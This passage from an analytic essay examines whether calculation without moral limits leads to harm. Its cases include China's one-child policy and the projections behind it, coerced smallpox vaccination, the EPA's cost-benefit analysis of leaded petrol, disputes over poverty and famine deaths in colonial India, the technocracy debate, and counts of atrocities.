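The totals are in millions. Even with one child per woman, the population grows at first because so many people are young. The last row is a crude version of Song's recommendation and ends near his target. The first row ends near the 4.3 billion that Song's group projected for 2080 if fertility stayed at three. Song and a colleague presented six such scenarios at a conference in Chengdu in 1979.

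The 4.3 billion figure depends on fertility staying at three for a century, although it had just fallen from almost six to below three in ten years. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, traced the assumption to a 1975 survey. Better data later put 1975 fertility at about 3.6, and Song and a co-author wrote in a footnote that the difference had no effect on the projection. In the example above, using 3.6 instead of 3 raises the 2080 total from 4.3 to 7.8 billion. Yi Fuxian, a long-standing critic of the policy, wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that China's population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without official limits. His figure is also an estimate, but it is much closer to what happened in countries where fertility was already falling.

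### What the target left out

The policy's target was a total population size, which took no account of whether people consented. In 1983 Chinese medical staff performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations and inserted 17.8 million contraceptive coils, according to official figures in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015). Some women would have chosen these procedures anyway, and the statistics don't separate them from women whom officials forced. But there were about nine million more abortions in 1983 than in 1978, before the one-child campaign began, when there were 5.4 million.

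Villagers resisted because they needed children's labour and valued large families. In 1984 the government began to allow many rural couples a second child if the first was a girl. It tightened enforcement again in 1991 by making local officials' careers depend on meeting birth targets. Fines for an extra child rose to two or three times the average yearly salary in many provinces, and some parents hid or abandoned children to avoid them.

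The target also left out the sex of the children. If boys and girls are equally likely, the chance of having no son is 1 in 64 for a couple with six children and 1 in 2 for a couple with one. Many Chinese parents relied on a son to support them in old age, so a limit on births gave them a strong reason to make sure the child they kept was a boy. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) uses estimates of 107 boys for every 100 girls at birth in 1980, 110 in 1990 and almost 117 in 2010, compared with a normal figure of about 106. In a year with 16 million births, a ratio of 117 means roughly 700,000 fewer girls than normal.

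Some of these girls were alive, but their parents had not registered them. Others died from neglect or infanticide, or were never born because their parents chose an abortion after a scan. The birth limits were not the only cause. South Korea had a similar imbalance around 1990 without any such limits. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that hundreds of thousands of Chinese girls were already missing before 1980, but it also cites a study that found no clear effect in those years.

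Ageing was predictable from Song's equations. In the last row of the projection, more than half of all people are 50 or over by 2030, compared with 15% in 1980. An engineer could have added a penalty for too few workers per pensioner, and the optimal fall in births would then have been slower. Adding consent would have been harder, because it isn't a quantity to trade against the others. A moral constraint would have ruled out forced operations, and planners would have had to accept the number of children people chose to have.

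### The claim of 400 million averted births

Chinese officials defended the policy by saying it had prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai found that the figure came from a late-1990s study by the government's birth-planning commission. Its researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rate from 1950 to 1970 and extended it, which gave 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998. The actual rate was 15.6. The gaps for every year since 1970 added up to 338 million births. Officials later raised this to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the whole total to the one-child policy.

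The official straight-line projection is a poor estimate of what China's birth rate would have been without the one-child policy. Whyte and colleagues looked at 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and never made birth limits compulsory. By 1998 their average rate had fallen to 22 per 1,000, halfway between the official projection for China and its actual rate. At least 70% of the fall in China's fertility since 1970 came before the policy. The average fell from almost six children per woman to about 2.75 during the 1970s, and then to about 1.5 over the following three decades.

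The earlier fall in fertility was not entirely voluntary. From the early 1970s, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", the government made people marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Village birth workers recorded women's menstrual cycles, and some factories had quotas for births as well as for output. Guo and her colleagues report one estimate that the campaign caused about half of the 1970s decline and another that it caused about 30%.

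Goodkind gives the best defence of the view that the one-child policy had a large effect. He argues that fertility would have risen again after 1979 because peasants were leaving collective farms and many couples had postponed children. He also counts later generations, since a girl who is not born in 1980 has no children in 2005. Wang and colleagues replied that he reached 400 million for the policy only by assuming that fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6 births per woman in a single year, and they reran his projection with smaller jumps.

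| Estimate | Assumed fertility without the limits | Period | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth-planning commission | Birth rate follows the 1950–70 trend | 1970–1998 | 338 million births |
| Goodkind | Falls as in Vietnam | 1970–2015 | 360 million people |
| Goodkind | Falls as in the 16 countries | 1970–2015 | 520 million people, 400 million of them due to one-child limits |
| Wang and colleagues' check | Rises to 3–3.5 in 1980, then falls | 1980–2015 | 130–239 million people |

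Wang and his co-authors don't endorse the last row either. They think the right comparison for the one-child policy is a continuation of the 1970s campaign, which would make the difference smaller still.

Comparisons at similar incomes support Goodkind's position more. When income per head passed $3,000, adjusted for prices, fertility was 1.5 births per woman in China and 1.9 in Vietnam. In India, Mongolia, Thailand, South Korea, Singapore and Japan it was 2.1 or higher. Taiwan's fertility did not fall to 1.5 until its income per head was about nine times China's. Vietnam had a two-child policy with much milder fines, so the difference between Vietnam and China may reflect how harshly China enforced its limits.

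But income is a poor measure of how ready Chinese families were for fewer children. China under Mao was very poor, but for its income it had low child mortality and many literate women, both of which usually lower fertility. Thailand's fertility followed nearly the same path as China's after the mid-1980s, without coercion. These comparisons suggest that strict enforcement after 1991 lowered fertility, perhaps by up to half a child per woman. Enforcement in the harshest years of the 1980s lowered it much less. In the series Goodkind uses, fertility rose from 2.2 in 1980 to 2.7 in 1985, partly because the government had relaxed its rules on late marriage, and was back to 2.2 in 1990.

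Even a correct count of averted births would not measure a gain. The leaders wanted higher income per head. A population 10% smaller has 11% more per head only if total output is unchanged, but the missing people would eventually have worked and added to output. The omitted-costs test also means subtracting the harm to women who had forced operations and to parents who lost their only child. Nobody has a good figure for either the benefit or the harm. If a milder two-child policy would have brought most of the same benefit, as Whyte and colleagues believe, the additional coercion is very hard to justify.

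### Who chose one child

Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child* argues, in its publisher's summary, that a few aerospace engineers "hijacked the population policymaking process". Guo and her colleagues largely follow her. They call the engineers' intervention a "pivotal catalyst" and say that the engineers used their numbers to defeat the more cautious arguments of social scientists. One objector, Liang Zhongtang, argued that rural families would find a one-child limit unthinkable.

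Other scholars, including Liang himself, think she credits Song with too much influence. In *Population, Policy, and Politics*, Wang, Cai and Gu (2013) ask why China alone chose so extreme a measure, and conclude that the idea came from party leaders and scientists supplied evidence for it. Goodkind compares Song's group to expert witnesses for a government that had already decided.

The dates support the critics. Mao complained in 1957 that China had plans for producing cloth and steel but "no plan for producing humans". The compulsory campaign of the 1970s began without help from demographers. Leaders were considering a one-child limit by 1978, as the large generation born after the famine of 1959–61 approached marriage. In June 1979 Chen Yun, one of the most powerful leaders, said the rule should be "only one is allowed". Senior officials learned of Song's projections only in early 1980.

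By the order test, the model did not produce the aim or the willingness to use force, but it may still have made the policy harsher. Two other leaders, Zhao Ziyang and Hu Yaobang, doubted that a limit of one child for almost everyone was feasible, and Song helped win the argument for the limit at a secret meeting in April 1980. In September the party announced the policy in an open letter to its members. The nearly universal limit lasted only until 1984, but the 1983 campaign took place while it was in force. The enabling claim fits this evidence better than the strong claim.

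Population projections also supported a less restrictive policy. Liang proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and waited between births. In 1985 Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts projected that his plan could keep China below the official limit of 1.2 billion people in 2000. Spacing births raises the average age at which women have children, so fewer generations are alive at once. If everyone lives to 75, three generations overlap when women have children at 25 on average, but only two and a half when they have them at 30, so the population is a sixth smaller with the same number of children per family. Wang, Dessalles and Chou (2020) later showed mathematically, in *Modeling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age*, that required gaps between births could reduce the population without limiting how many children couples had.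 Required gaps would still have restricted people's choices, but officials would have had less reason to force sterilisations.

Western readers of *The Limits to Growth* had similar models and similar fears, but their governments did not limit families to one child. India is a closer comparison. Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties in 1975, censored the press and sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many under pressure. Voters removed it in March 1977, and sterilisations fell steeply. Chinese women had no elections, independent courts or free press through which to stop the 1983 campaign. Of the three explanations, unchecked power best explains why the coercion could reach such a scale, and the leaders' existing wish for strict limits explains why they used that power on families.

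Unchecked power also helps to explain why the policy lasted so long. The open letter had said it would last about 30 years, and Song's plan called for fertility to rise again after 20 to 40 years. The 2000 census showed fertility well below replacement, but the birth-planning commission refused to accept the figures and warned of a rebound. In 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing the policy out. By the conflict test, the commission's interest in its own survival mattered more than the calculation, which no longer supported the limit. In *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, Wang, Gu and Cai (2016) think the policy ended at least ten years too late. They blame some fellow academics for misinforming the government, though they credit others with informing it.

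### Births since the limit ended

The government allowed all couples two children from January 2016 and three from 2021. Births rose briefly in 2016 and then fell faster than before. In *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline*, Fang and Liu attribute the fall to most women no longer wanting as many children as the rules allowed. Guo and her colleagues blame the high cost of raising children, unequal treatment of women and the habit of having only one child. The old policy may have helped create that habit. In 2025 the government introduced a childcare subsidy and began making the last year of preschool free.

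These measures have not yet raised births. Yi (2026), in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*, reports that China recorded 7.92 million births in 2025, down from 9.54 million the year before. When the one-child policy ended, the projection for 2025 was 14.33 million. Rossi (2026), in *From control to incentives*, cites United Nations estimates that the population will shrink by about 204 million by 2054 and could fall below one billion by 2070.

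Song wanted China to have about 700 million people in 2080. *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* (Zhang, 2025) projects that the population will fall to about 400 million some time after 2083 if birth and death rates stay at their 2023 levels. Like Song's projection of 4.3 billion, that figure comes from holding fertility fixed for decades, and it could be just as wrong.

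## Smallpox, leaded petrol and the long rise in living standards

The eradication of smallpox, which killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, is probably the best single case for the defenders of calculation. Indian health workers helped to end the disease by going from house to house looking for people who had it. Some of them used force, as did officials who looked for pregnant women in villages a few years later under China's one-child policy. Defenders also cite the removal of lead from American petrol and the long rise in incomes and life expectancy. Good results in these cases don't prove that calculation produced them.

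### From vaccinating everyone to finding outbreaks

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign, smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people and killed about 2 million. The WHO planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every affected country. Suppose a patient would infect five others if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population is immune, the patient infects 5 × (1 − v) people, which is less than one when v is above 80%.

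But unvaccinated people often lived close together, in slums or migrant camps, and smallpox could keep spreading among them in a country that had passed the 80% vaccination target. Travellers also carried it long distances. India ran 10,800 trains a day in 1972–73, according to Harvard's case study *Smallpox* (2025), and an infected person usually felt well for more than a week. The target also gave vaccinators a bad incentive. Because their superiors counted vaccinations, some repeatedly vaccinated the same schoolchildren, who were easy to reach. The count was a proxy measure, like the body count in Vietnam, and could rise while the disease kept spreading.

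At the end of 1966, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little smallpox vaccine for the usual method, so he asked missionaries with radios to report cases. His team then vaccinated the people around each case and those in the places the disease would probably reach next. The outbreaks stopped long before the team could have vaccinated 80% of the region.

The method suited smallpox unusually well. Patients had an obvious rash and were rarely infectious before they felt ill, no animal carried the virus, and vaccination in the first few days after exposure usually prevented serious illness. If a patient would otherwise infect five people on average, and a team protects 90% of them in time, he infects only 0.5 on average. Ten cases then lead to five, and those five lead to two or three, even if nobody else in the region is immune.

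In the autumn of 1973, Indian health workers searched two northern states and found about 10,000 unreported smallpox cases. *India and the Himalayan Area*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, describes how special teams checked diagnoses, contained outbreaks and traced each one to its source. The WHO broke its purchasing rules to buy them Indian-made jeeps because the normal procedure would have taken too long. The teams could change where they went next as new reports came in, whereas Chinese officials in 1959 kept collecting fixed grain quotas after the harvest had failed. India recorded its last case in May 1975, and the last natural case anywhere was in Somalia in 1977.

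The campaign cost about $300 million from 1967 to 1979, and the affected countries paid roughly two thirds of that. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself against smallpox, so two years of American savings would have covered the campaign's full cost.

The number of deaths prevented is less certain, because without the campaign countries would have gone on vaccinating and deaths would have fallen from the 1967 level of two million a year. Holding that level fixed from 1980 onward gives a total of more than 90 million, but this repeats the mistake Song Jian made when he held Chinese fertility fixed. If deaths had averaged only a tenth of the 1967 level, the campaign would still have prevented about nine million by now, at a cost of roughly $33 each.

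### Vaccination by force

The historian Paul Greenough found that American doctors working for the WHO in South Asia in 1973–75 intimidated local health officials and used coercion in the last stages of the smallpox eradication campaign. In one of his examples, from the Indian state of Bihar in 1975, health officials arrived at a tribal family's house with police and vaccinated the family against their will (recounted in Nepali Times, *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*). Juran, Trivedi and Kolivras (2017), in *Considering the “public” in public health*, argue that forcible vaccination and quarantine violated people's rights, and that many had refused for religious reasons.

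Nobody knows how common coerced vaccination was. Nepali Times says it was not common, and *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* calls force the exception. But the latter also reports that WHO staff worked with politicians, police and soldiers to plan forcible vaccination, and that almost everyone involved played this down afterwards, so participants' accounts probably understate it. The India Forum describes the response to an outbreak at Pawapuri, a pilgrimage centre, as a "search and destroy" strategy.

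A health officer could have defended force with a calculation. Late in the campaign, a single hidden case might restart the disease, so the officer would multiply even a tiny chance of failure by millions of future deaths, and no individual's refusal could outweigh the result. Such an officer counts everyone equally but recognises no moral constraint. Many people would accept compulsory vaccination during an epidemic because the injury is usually small and the person vaccinated benefits too, but the calculation does not restrict force to such cases.

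Force may not even have been efficient. Greenough thought it caused resentment that could have hurt later vaccination campaigns. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of lessons for malaria, Foege believed that Nigerians took part mainly because they trusted their own leaders. In Bangladesh, vaccinators arrived during a cholera epidemic they could do nothing about, which frustrated people.

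In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the WHO's assembly that it eradicate smallpox, a goal that did not come from calculating costs and benefits. The Soviet state, which had taken grain from starving villages in 1933, later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to help, because they could stop paying for vaccination once the disease was gone. The campaign needed some people who cared about the victims and others who simply wanted the disease gone for their own reasons.

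### How lead got into petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005) recount in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* that he passed over ethanol, which anybody could make, for a product the company could patent. In 1922 Pierre du Pont, who headed General Motors, described the compound in a letter as "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin". Fifteen workers died making it and hundreds fell ill.

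The US Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts and gave it seven months. Its members found no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol but warned that longer experience might reveal slow poisoning. For decades, the industry paid for most of the research and told critics to prove that ordinary exposure did harm. Its leading medical expert, Robert Kehoe, argued that workers had only a little more lead in their blood than unexposed people. But his comparison group, from a remote part of Mexico, was also exposed to lead because its members ate from lead-glazed dishes.

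This fits the strong claim well. The companies sold leaded petrol because it was profitable, not because they wished to harm the children who breathed the exhaust. Mistaken beliefs could be partly to blame, since the managers may have believed Kehoe, but they also had a financial reason not to look for better evidence.

### The analysis of 1985

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refineries to remove most of the lead from petrol over several years. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits, but backed down after a public outcry. The following year Alvin Alm, the agency's deputy head, asked its economists whether it should cut lead further. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) studied a cut from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.10.

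To estimate the cost, they used a computer model that found the cheapest way for refineries to meet demand. They ran it once with the old lead limit and again with the new one, and took the difference. Their results for 1986, the first full year, were:

| | Millions of 1983 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Children's health and schooling | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Other air pollution | 222 |
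| Car maintenance | 914 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Refining costs | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |
| Net benefit without blood pressure | 1,316 |

The economists based the figure for children on national blood tests from the late 1970s, which had shown that lead in blood rose and fell with lead in petrol. They used these results to predict that the rule would keep 172,000 children below the level at which doctors recommended treatment. They then multiplied that number by $3,500 per child, which covered $900 for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching.

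The blood pressure figure depends mostly on 5,160 deaths among middle-aged white men, valued at $1 million each. The agency's guidelines allowed values from $400,000 to $7 million. The link to blood pressure was also new, so officials did not rely on it when they set the limit.

These figures leave out a lot of harm to children. The economists did not count lasting damage that treatment and extra lessons could not undo, or any harm to children who would have been below the treatment level even without the rule. They estimated that the rule would bring 1.7 million children below a lower level, at which some studies had already found effects. Counting these losses would have strengthened the case for the rule.

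But the rule would have passed even if children's health had been given no weight. Savings on maintenance and fuel came to $1,101 million, nearly twice the refining cost. Because the rule both saved motorists money overall and protected children, the case can't show what the agency would have done if protecting children had meant a net loss. Motorists did not all gain equally. Argonne National Laboratory's *Effects on minority and low-income households of the EPA proposal to reduce leaded gasoline use* found comparatively high costs for poorer car owners, who more often had cars that needed leaded fuel.

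The analysis did change the policy. Of the limits the economists compared, the tightest gave the largest net benefit, and the agency adopted it in March 1985. Clark and Miller (1987) report in *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the rule was stricter than officials had first intended, which raised its net benefit by $6.7 billion. Although they were reviewing their own agency's work, they did not find that analysis always favoured protection. Of fifteen major studies, two led to stricter rules and three to lighter ones, and only six put a money value on the net benefits.

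By the order test, calculation guided the decision here. But Alm had chosen the subject carefully. One of the economists said Alm wanted to show that the agency's new methods were more than a sophisticated way of rejecting regulation.

### Whether the same method would have failed in 1973

Ackerman and colleagues argue that the 1985 analysis was possible only because the agency had acted without one in 1973. Officials admitted then that they had not quantified the benefits, and called the rule a prudent way to prevent unnecessary exposure. The fall in lead that followed produced the blood data that the later economists relied on, and the best-known study linking low-level lead to children's intelligence appeared only in 1979. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the agency might still be waiting to act if it had needed a favourable cost-benefit analysis first.

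Alan Carlin, an economist at the agency, had a stake in the argument because the same article attacks a study he co-wrote on dams in the Grand Canyon. In *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Carlin (2005) replies that nobody can know how an analysis in 1973 would have come out. He argues that economists could have used reasonable assumptions where they lacked data, or described some benefits in words. He adds that removing the first part of a pollutant usually costs less and achieves more than removing the last.

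A rough calculation supports him. In 1973 the agency expected the rule to add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of a gallon, or under $100 million a year on the roughly 100 billion gallons Americans bought. At the 1985 value per child, adjusted for inflation, protecting about 65,000 children a year would have covered that cost. An official who saw only a one-in-five chance of protecting 500,000 should still have approved the rule, because the expected number protected was 100,000.

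But officials who must defend their figures in court are reluctant to make up probabilities, and the lead industry would have attacked every one. Ackerman and colleagues also cite Randall Lutter, an economist who proposed valuing lead removal by what parents spend to treat their children for lead exposure. On that basis, the agency had overstated the benefits by a factor of as much as eight. Expected utility theory can handle missing evidence, but in practice an analyst may count an unmeasured harm as zero, and analysts who oppose a regulation have a strong incentive to do so.

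Removing lead from petrol is also an unusually favourable example. Freeman, in *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I*, lists it among the American environmental policies whose benefits exceeded their costs, along with the control of particles in the air. Water pollution control and many pesticide rules failed the same test. This could be evidence against those laws or against the way economists value a clean river.

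Congress called for the public to be protected from lead in a 1970 clean air law, which it passed without a cost-benefit analysis. Reagan's order to maximise net benefits came eleven years later.

### Three explanations of rising incomes

Global average life expectancy was about 30 years two centuries ago and is now above 70. Average income has risen more than tenfold. Writers who defend reason and markets agree on these gains but disagree about what caused them.

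Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), credits the rise in living standards to reason and science together with humanism, the view that the well-being of individual people is what matters. His idea of reason is broader than instrumental rationality, since it includes arguing about ends and finding that one's own interests have no special claim. Horkheimer would have said the modern world had lost this kind of reason. Pinker's evidence can't easily separate the effects of better methods from those of kinder aims, because both spread in the same period.

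Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what sustained growth requires. He emphasises useful knowledge and distinguishes knowing that a technique works from knowing why. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox protected people from smallpox, though he did not know what a virus was. Inventors who do not know why a technique works soon run out of ways to improve it, but once science and craft inform each other, each discovery makes the next one easier.

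Mokyr comes closest to crediting instrumental reasoning, since useful knowledge is knowledge of means. But people can use such knowledge equally well for bad ends. Before the First World War, German chemists learned to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air, and factories used it for both fertiliser and explosives. Mokyr also credits a belief that knowledge should improve ordinary life, and Europe's political divisions, which let thinkers with unpopular ideas move to another country.

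Deirdre McCloskey, also an economic historian, denies that calculation caused the rise in living standards. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) she argues that people had traded, saved and kept careful accounts for thousands of years in many countries without anything like modern growth. In her account, that growth began because people in the Netherlands and Britain started to speak of merchants and inventors with respect and left them free to try things. She thinks economists are wrong to reduce all the virtues to prudence.

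Her argument about timing is good, and the plantation account books support it, since even there precise measurement did not explain most of the rise in slave productivity. But respect is hard to measure, and people may admire merchants because trade has already made the country rich. Britain was also the leading slave-trading nation for much of the eighteenth century, so only some people gained the new dignity.

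### How many people were poor

Pinker writes that industrial capitalism "launched the Great Escape from universal poverty in the 19th century", using a graph in which about 90% of the world lived in extreme poverty in 1820. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, reject the graph for two main reasons. First, its early figures come from estimates of GDP, which leave out much of what people grew or gathered for themselves. If a landowner clears a common forest for timber, GDP rises, even if the villagers lose their fuel and some of their food. Second, the graph uses a poverty line of $1.90 a day, which is based on prices across the whole economy rather than the prices of necessities.

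They prefer to ask whether a labourer could buy a basic basket of food, fuel and clothing. Using this approach, Robert Allen, the economic historian who simulated Soviet growth, put extreme poverty at 5 to 10% in England in 1688 and 23% in part of India in 1810. The choice of measure can reverse a trend:

| Extreme poverty in China | 1990 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below $1.90 a day | 66% | 19% |
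| Unable to afford the basket | 0.2% | 24% |

Food was cheap in China in 1990 because the state fixed its price. Michail Moatsos produced the second row but doubted it, because people may not have been able to find goods at official prices. His global figures show poverty falling from roughly three quarters of people in 1820 to about 10% in 2018. Sullivan and Hickel object that his early figures again rely on the growth of national income.

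Their own wage evidence has a similar weakness. They use the wages of unskilled workers in towns and mostly assume 250 days of paid work a year, but most people lived in the countryside, and many could not find that much work. A family could also afford the basket and still lose several children to infections that nobody knew how to prevent. In the English figures they use, life expectancy in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries was under 36 years. They make a good case that universal destitution is a myth, but a much weaker case that the later gains were small.

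The two sides also define capitalism differently. Pinker starts with factories, while Sullivan and Hickel start with the conquests and slave trade of the sixteenth century, so their account centres on deaths that his leaves out. They date improvement to the 1880s in north-western Europe and the middle of the twentieth century in most poor countries, and credit it to labour and anti-colonial movements. Vaccines, clean water and antibiotics spread over much the same period, and Sullivan and Hickel concede that the causes need more research. If they are right, the humane objective came largely from poor people, once they had enough power to insist on it.

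### Deaths in colonial India

Sullivan and Hickel estimate that India had between 50 and 165 million excess deaths from 1881 to 1920. The range is wide because they use two different baselines for a normal death rate.

| | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Excess over India in the 1880s (millions) | Excess over early modern England (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1881–90 | 37.2 | – | 27 |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 | 49 |
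| 1901–10 | 39.9 | 8 | 37 |
| 1911–20 | 44.2 | 21 | 52 |
| Total | | 50 | 165 |

For the 1890s, the lower figure is (44.6 − 37.2)/1,000 × about 285 million people × 10 years = 21 million. The higher figure uses the English rate, 27.18, instead of 37.2. Over the whole period, raising the normal rate by one death per 1,000 lowers the total by about 11 million deaths. Al Jazeera's *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years* gives a number near the middle, which does not come from a separate calculation.

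No Indian records show that the death rate before British rule was as low as England's, and India had more malaria. The lower figure is safer, but British policy did not necessarily cause all of those deaths either. The 1918 influenza killed between 12 and 20 million people in India, which could account for most of that decade's excess deaths. Hickel and Sullivan reply in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule* that hunger made the epidemic deadlier, and they blame the government for requisitioning grain. That may explain part of the toll, but influenza also killed millions in countries with no colonial government.

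In *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy accepts that the famines were terrible but blames the weather. In 1877 rainfall was 30% below normal, the worst shortage in over a century of records, and it struck the dry Deccan plateau hardest. He asks why the British would have starved the south and spared the north. Hickel answers that the north was not spared, since its death rate rose from 41.2 to 47.6 per 1,000 between the 1890s and the 1900s and was higher than the south's. The correction is fair, although plague caused many of the northern deaths.

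The number of people who die in a drought depends partly on how the government responds. In *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), the economist Tamoghna Halder compares two decisions by one official, Richard Temple. During a famine in Bihar in 1874, Temple gave fairly generous relief, and few people starved. Critics attacked the expense. In the Deccan in 1877, he cut the ration to a pound of grain a day, and people who could work had to do heavy labour for it. Millions died. The second drought was much worse, so the comparison isn't exact, but Temple knew from experience that relief could work. Saving money and a doctrine that famine was a natural check on population both played a part in his change of policy.

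Major famines became rare in India after 1900, although droughts did not. Roy credits mainly the railways, which moved grain to places with bad harvests. Developing Economics partly accepts this but points out that nobody built the railways to prevent famine. Here, people who wanted trade and profit saved lives without intending to. Halder also credits officials who had come to believe they should prevent deaths and who followed relief rules the government had written in the 1880s. In 1943 Bengal still had its railways and its relief rules, but the wartime government never formally declared a famine, and about three million people died.

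## Counts of mass killing and studies of people taught to calculate

Most of the evidence on both sides of the dispute over whether rational-choice reasoning without moral limits leads to mass harm comes from cases chosen to make a point, so it can be accurate and still mislead. For example, critics of British rule in India cite the famines, while its defenders cite the railways. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by counting every large atrocity over two centuries. Others have compared people who learned to calculate with similar people who did not.

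### A quarrel over which cases to use

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), Glen Weyl, an economist who designs auctions and voting rules, attacked the view that governments should leave most policy to experts trained in formal methods of optimisation. He argued that such experts come from a narrow part of society and tend not to notice when their models leave out something that doesn't affect people like them. He also argued that if the public may judge only the final results, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the plan. His examples include the Soviet famine in Ukraine, the planned city of Brasília and the rapid privatisation of Eastern Europe after communism.

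Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, complained in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that critics of planning always return to the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília and Robert Moses's rebuilding of New York. He used the critics' hostile vocabulary to describe schemes that most people now approve of. He described compulsory vaccination, for example, as experts with mathematical models forcing their plan on an unwilling public, and noted that tens of thousands of people demonstrated against it in nineteenth-century England. He asked whether James Scott's book on state planning proves that such schemes fail, or whether it collects failures that are interesting because they are rare. He also pointed out that Weyl's examples don't fit Weyl's own definition of technocracy, because nobody chose the Soviet leaders for their merit, Moses had no formal training in planning,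 and nobody tested Brasília's design at a small scale before building the city.

Replying in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl admitted that he had misjudged some of the people he criticised, but noted that several of his examples were not on the usual list. He also objected to Alexander's examples of success, including the court-ordered desegregation of American schools, which Weyl credited to decades of activism. Weyl is right that this is a poor example, and another reason is that the judges were enforcing a right they thought held whatever the consequences. That is closer to applying a moral constraint than to optimising anything.

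Alexander is right about selection, but counting successes wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose governments tried 1,000 large schemes, of which 980 saved 10,000 lives each and 20 killed a million people each. Although 98% of the schemes succeeded, together they killed 20 million people and saved only 9.8 million. With different numbers, they could have saved more people than they killed. Nobody has compiled a full list of such schemes, and it would be hard to agree on what belongs on it.

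Alexander also argued that fixed rules protect people from biased officials. An admissions officer can reject applicants from a group he dislikes, but not if the school must admit those with the highest exam scores, and anyone can inspect that rule. This is a good argument for rules where officials are the main danger. China's fixed grain quotas had the same advantage, but they also made honest reports of hunger useless.

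In an earlier essay, *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, Alexander wrote that people who try to reason systematically about society already know about these failures and work hard to avoid repeating them. Knowing the history probably helps, but Mao still repeated the Soviet mistake he had warned his party about.

### Counting atrocities since 1800

Weyl describes the famine in Ukraine as an accident that happened because Stalin's circle distrusted anyone who brought bad news. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and colleagues, lists the same famine among intentional killings, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse to destroy Ukrainian independence movements. Neither description fits the evidence well, since Moscow knew about the starvation early on but historians have found no order to starve Ukrainians.

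Althaus and colleagues found 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. They sorted the larger ones by type of government and by whether the killers' motive was fanatical. They define fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. In practice, most of the events they classed as fanatical involved totalitarian communism, fascist nationalism or religious fundamentalism.

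They attribute 69% of the deaths to fanatical actors, 16% to non-fanatical actors, and the remaining 15% to neither group. These shares cover only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 253 million of the 266 million deaths. They class eight of the ten worst atrocities as mainly fanatical. The exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold, which they blame on greed, and the First World War, which they blame on rivalry between states.

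This apparently strong support for the fanaticism explanation depends on which deaths they included. They left out the famines in British India (25 to 30 million deaths by their estimate) and China's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million) because they judged those deaths unintended. They also left out most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. The table adds these deaths back, using 27.5 million for India and 30 million for the two slave trades together.

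| Deaths included | Total (millions) | Fanatical | Non-fanatical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 253 | 69% | 16% |
| With famines in British India, as non-fanatical | 281 | 62% | 24% |
| With the Great Leap Forward too, as fanatical | 311 | 66% | 22% |
| With the Great Leap Forward too, as non-fanatical | 311 | 56% | 31% |
| The previous row, with the slave trades as non-fanatical | 341 | 51% | 37% |

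Fanatical actors still account for just over half of the deaths in the last row. That row is also biased against the fanaticism explanation, because it adds the slave trades but none of the religious wars from before 1800. The fanatical share would fall to 39% if one accepted Sullivan and Hickel's highest estimate for India, 165 million excess deaths, while counting the Great Leap Forward as non-fanatical and leaving out the slave trades. But their highest estimate for India depends on the doubtful English baseline, and their lower one is safer.

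Leaving out unintended deaths matters more than the percentages suggest. The strong claim is largely about people who die because a planner wants something else and doesn't care what happens to them. A grain official who ignores hungry peasants, for example, kills them without wanting them dead. Althaus and colleagues exclude such deaths because intentional killings reveal more about what the killers ultimately want. That is sensible for their purpose, but it removes much of the evidence needed to test the strong claim.

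They were not entirely consistent about this. For the Taiping Rebellion, a religious war in nineteenth-century China that killed more than 20 million people, they also counted deaths from hunger and disease, because the records don't separate these from violent deaths. They estimate that violence directly caused about half of the deaths. Removing the other half would lower the fanatical share only slightly, to about 67%.

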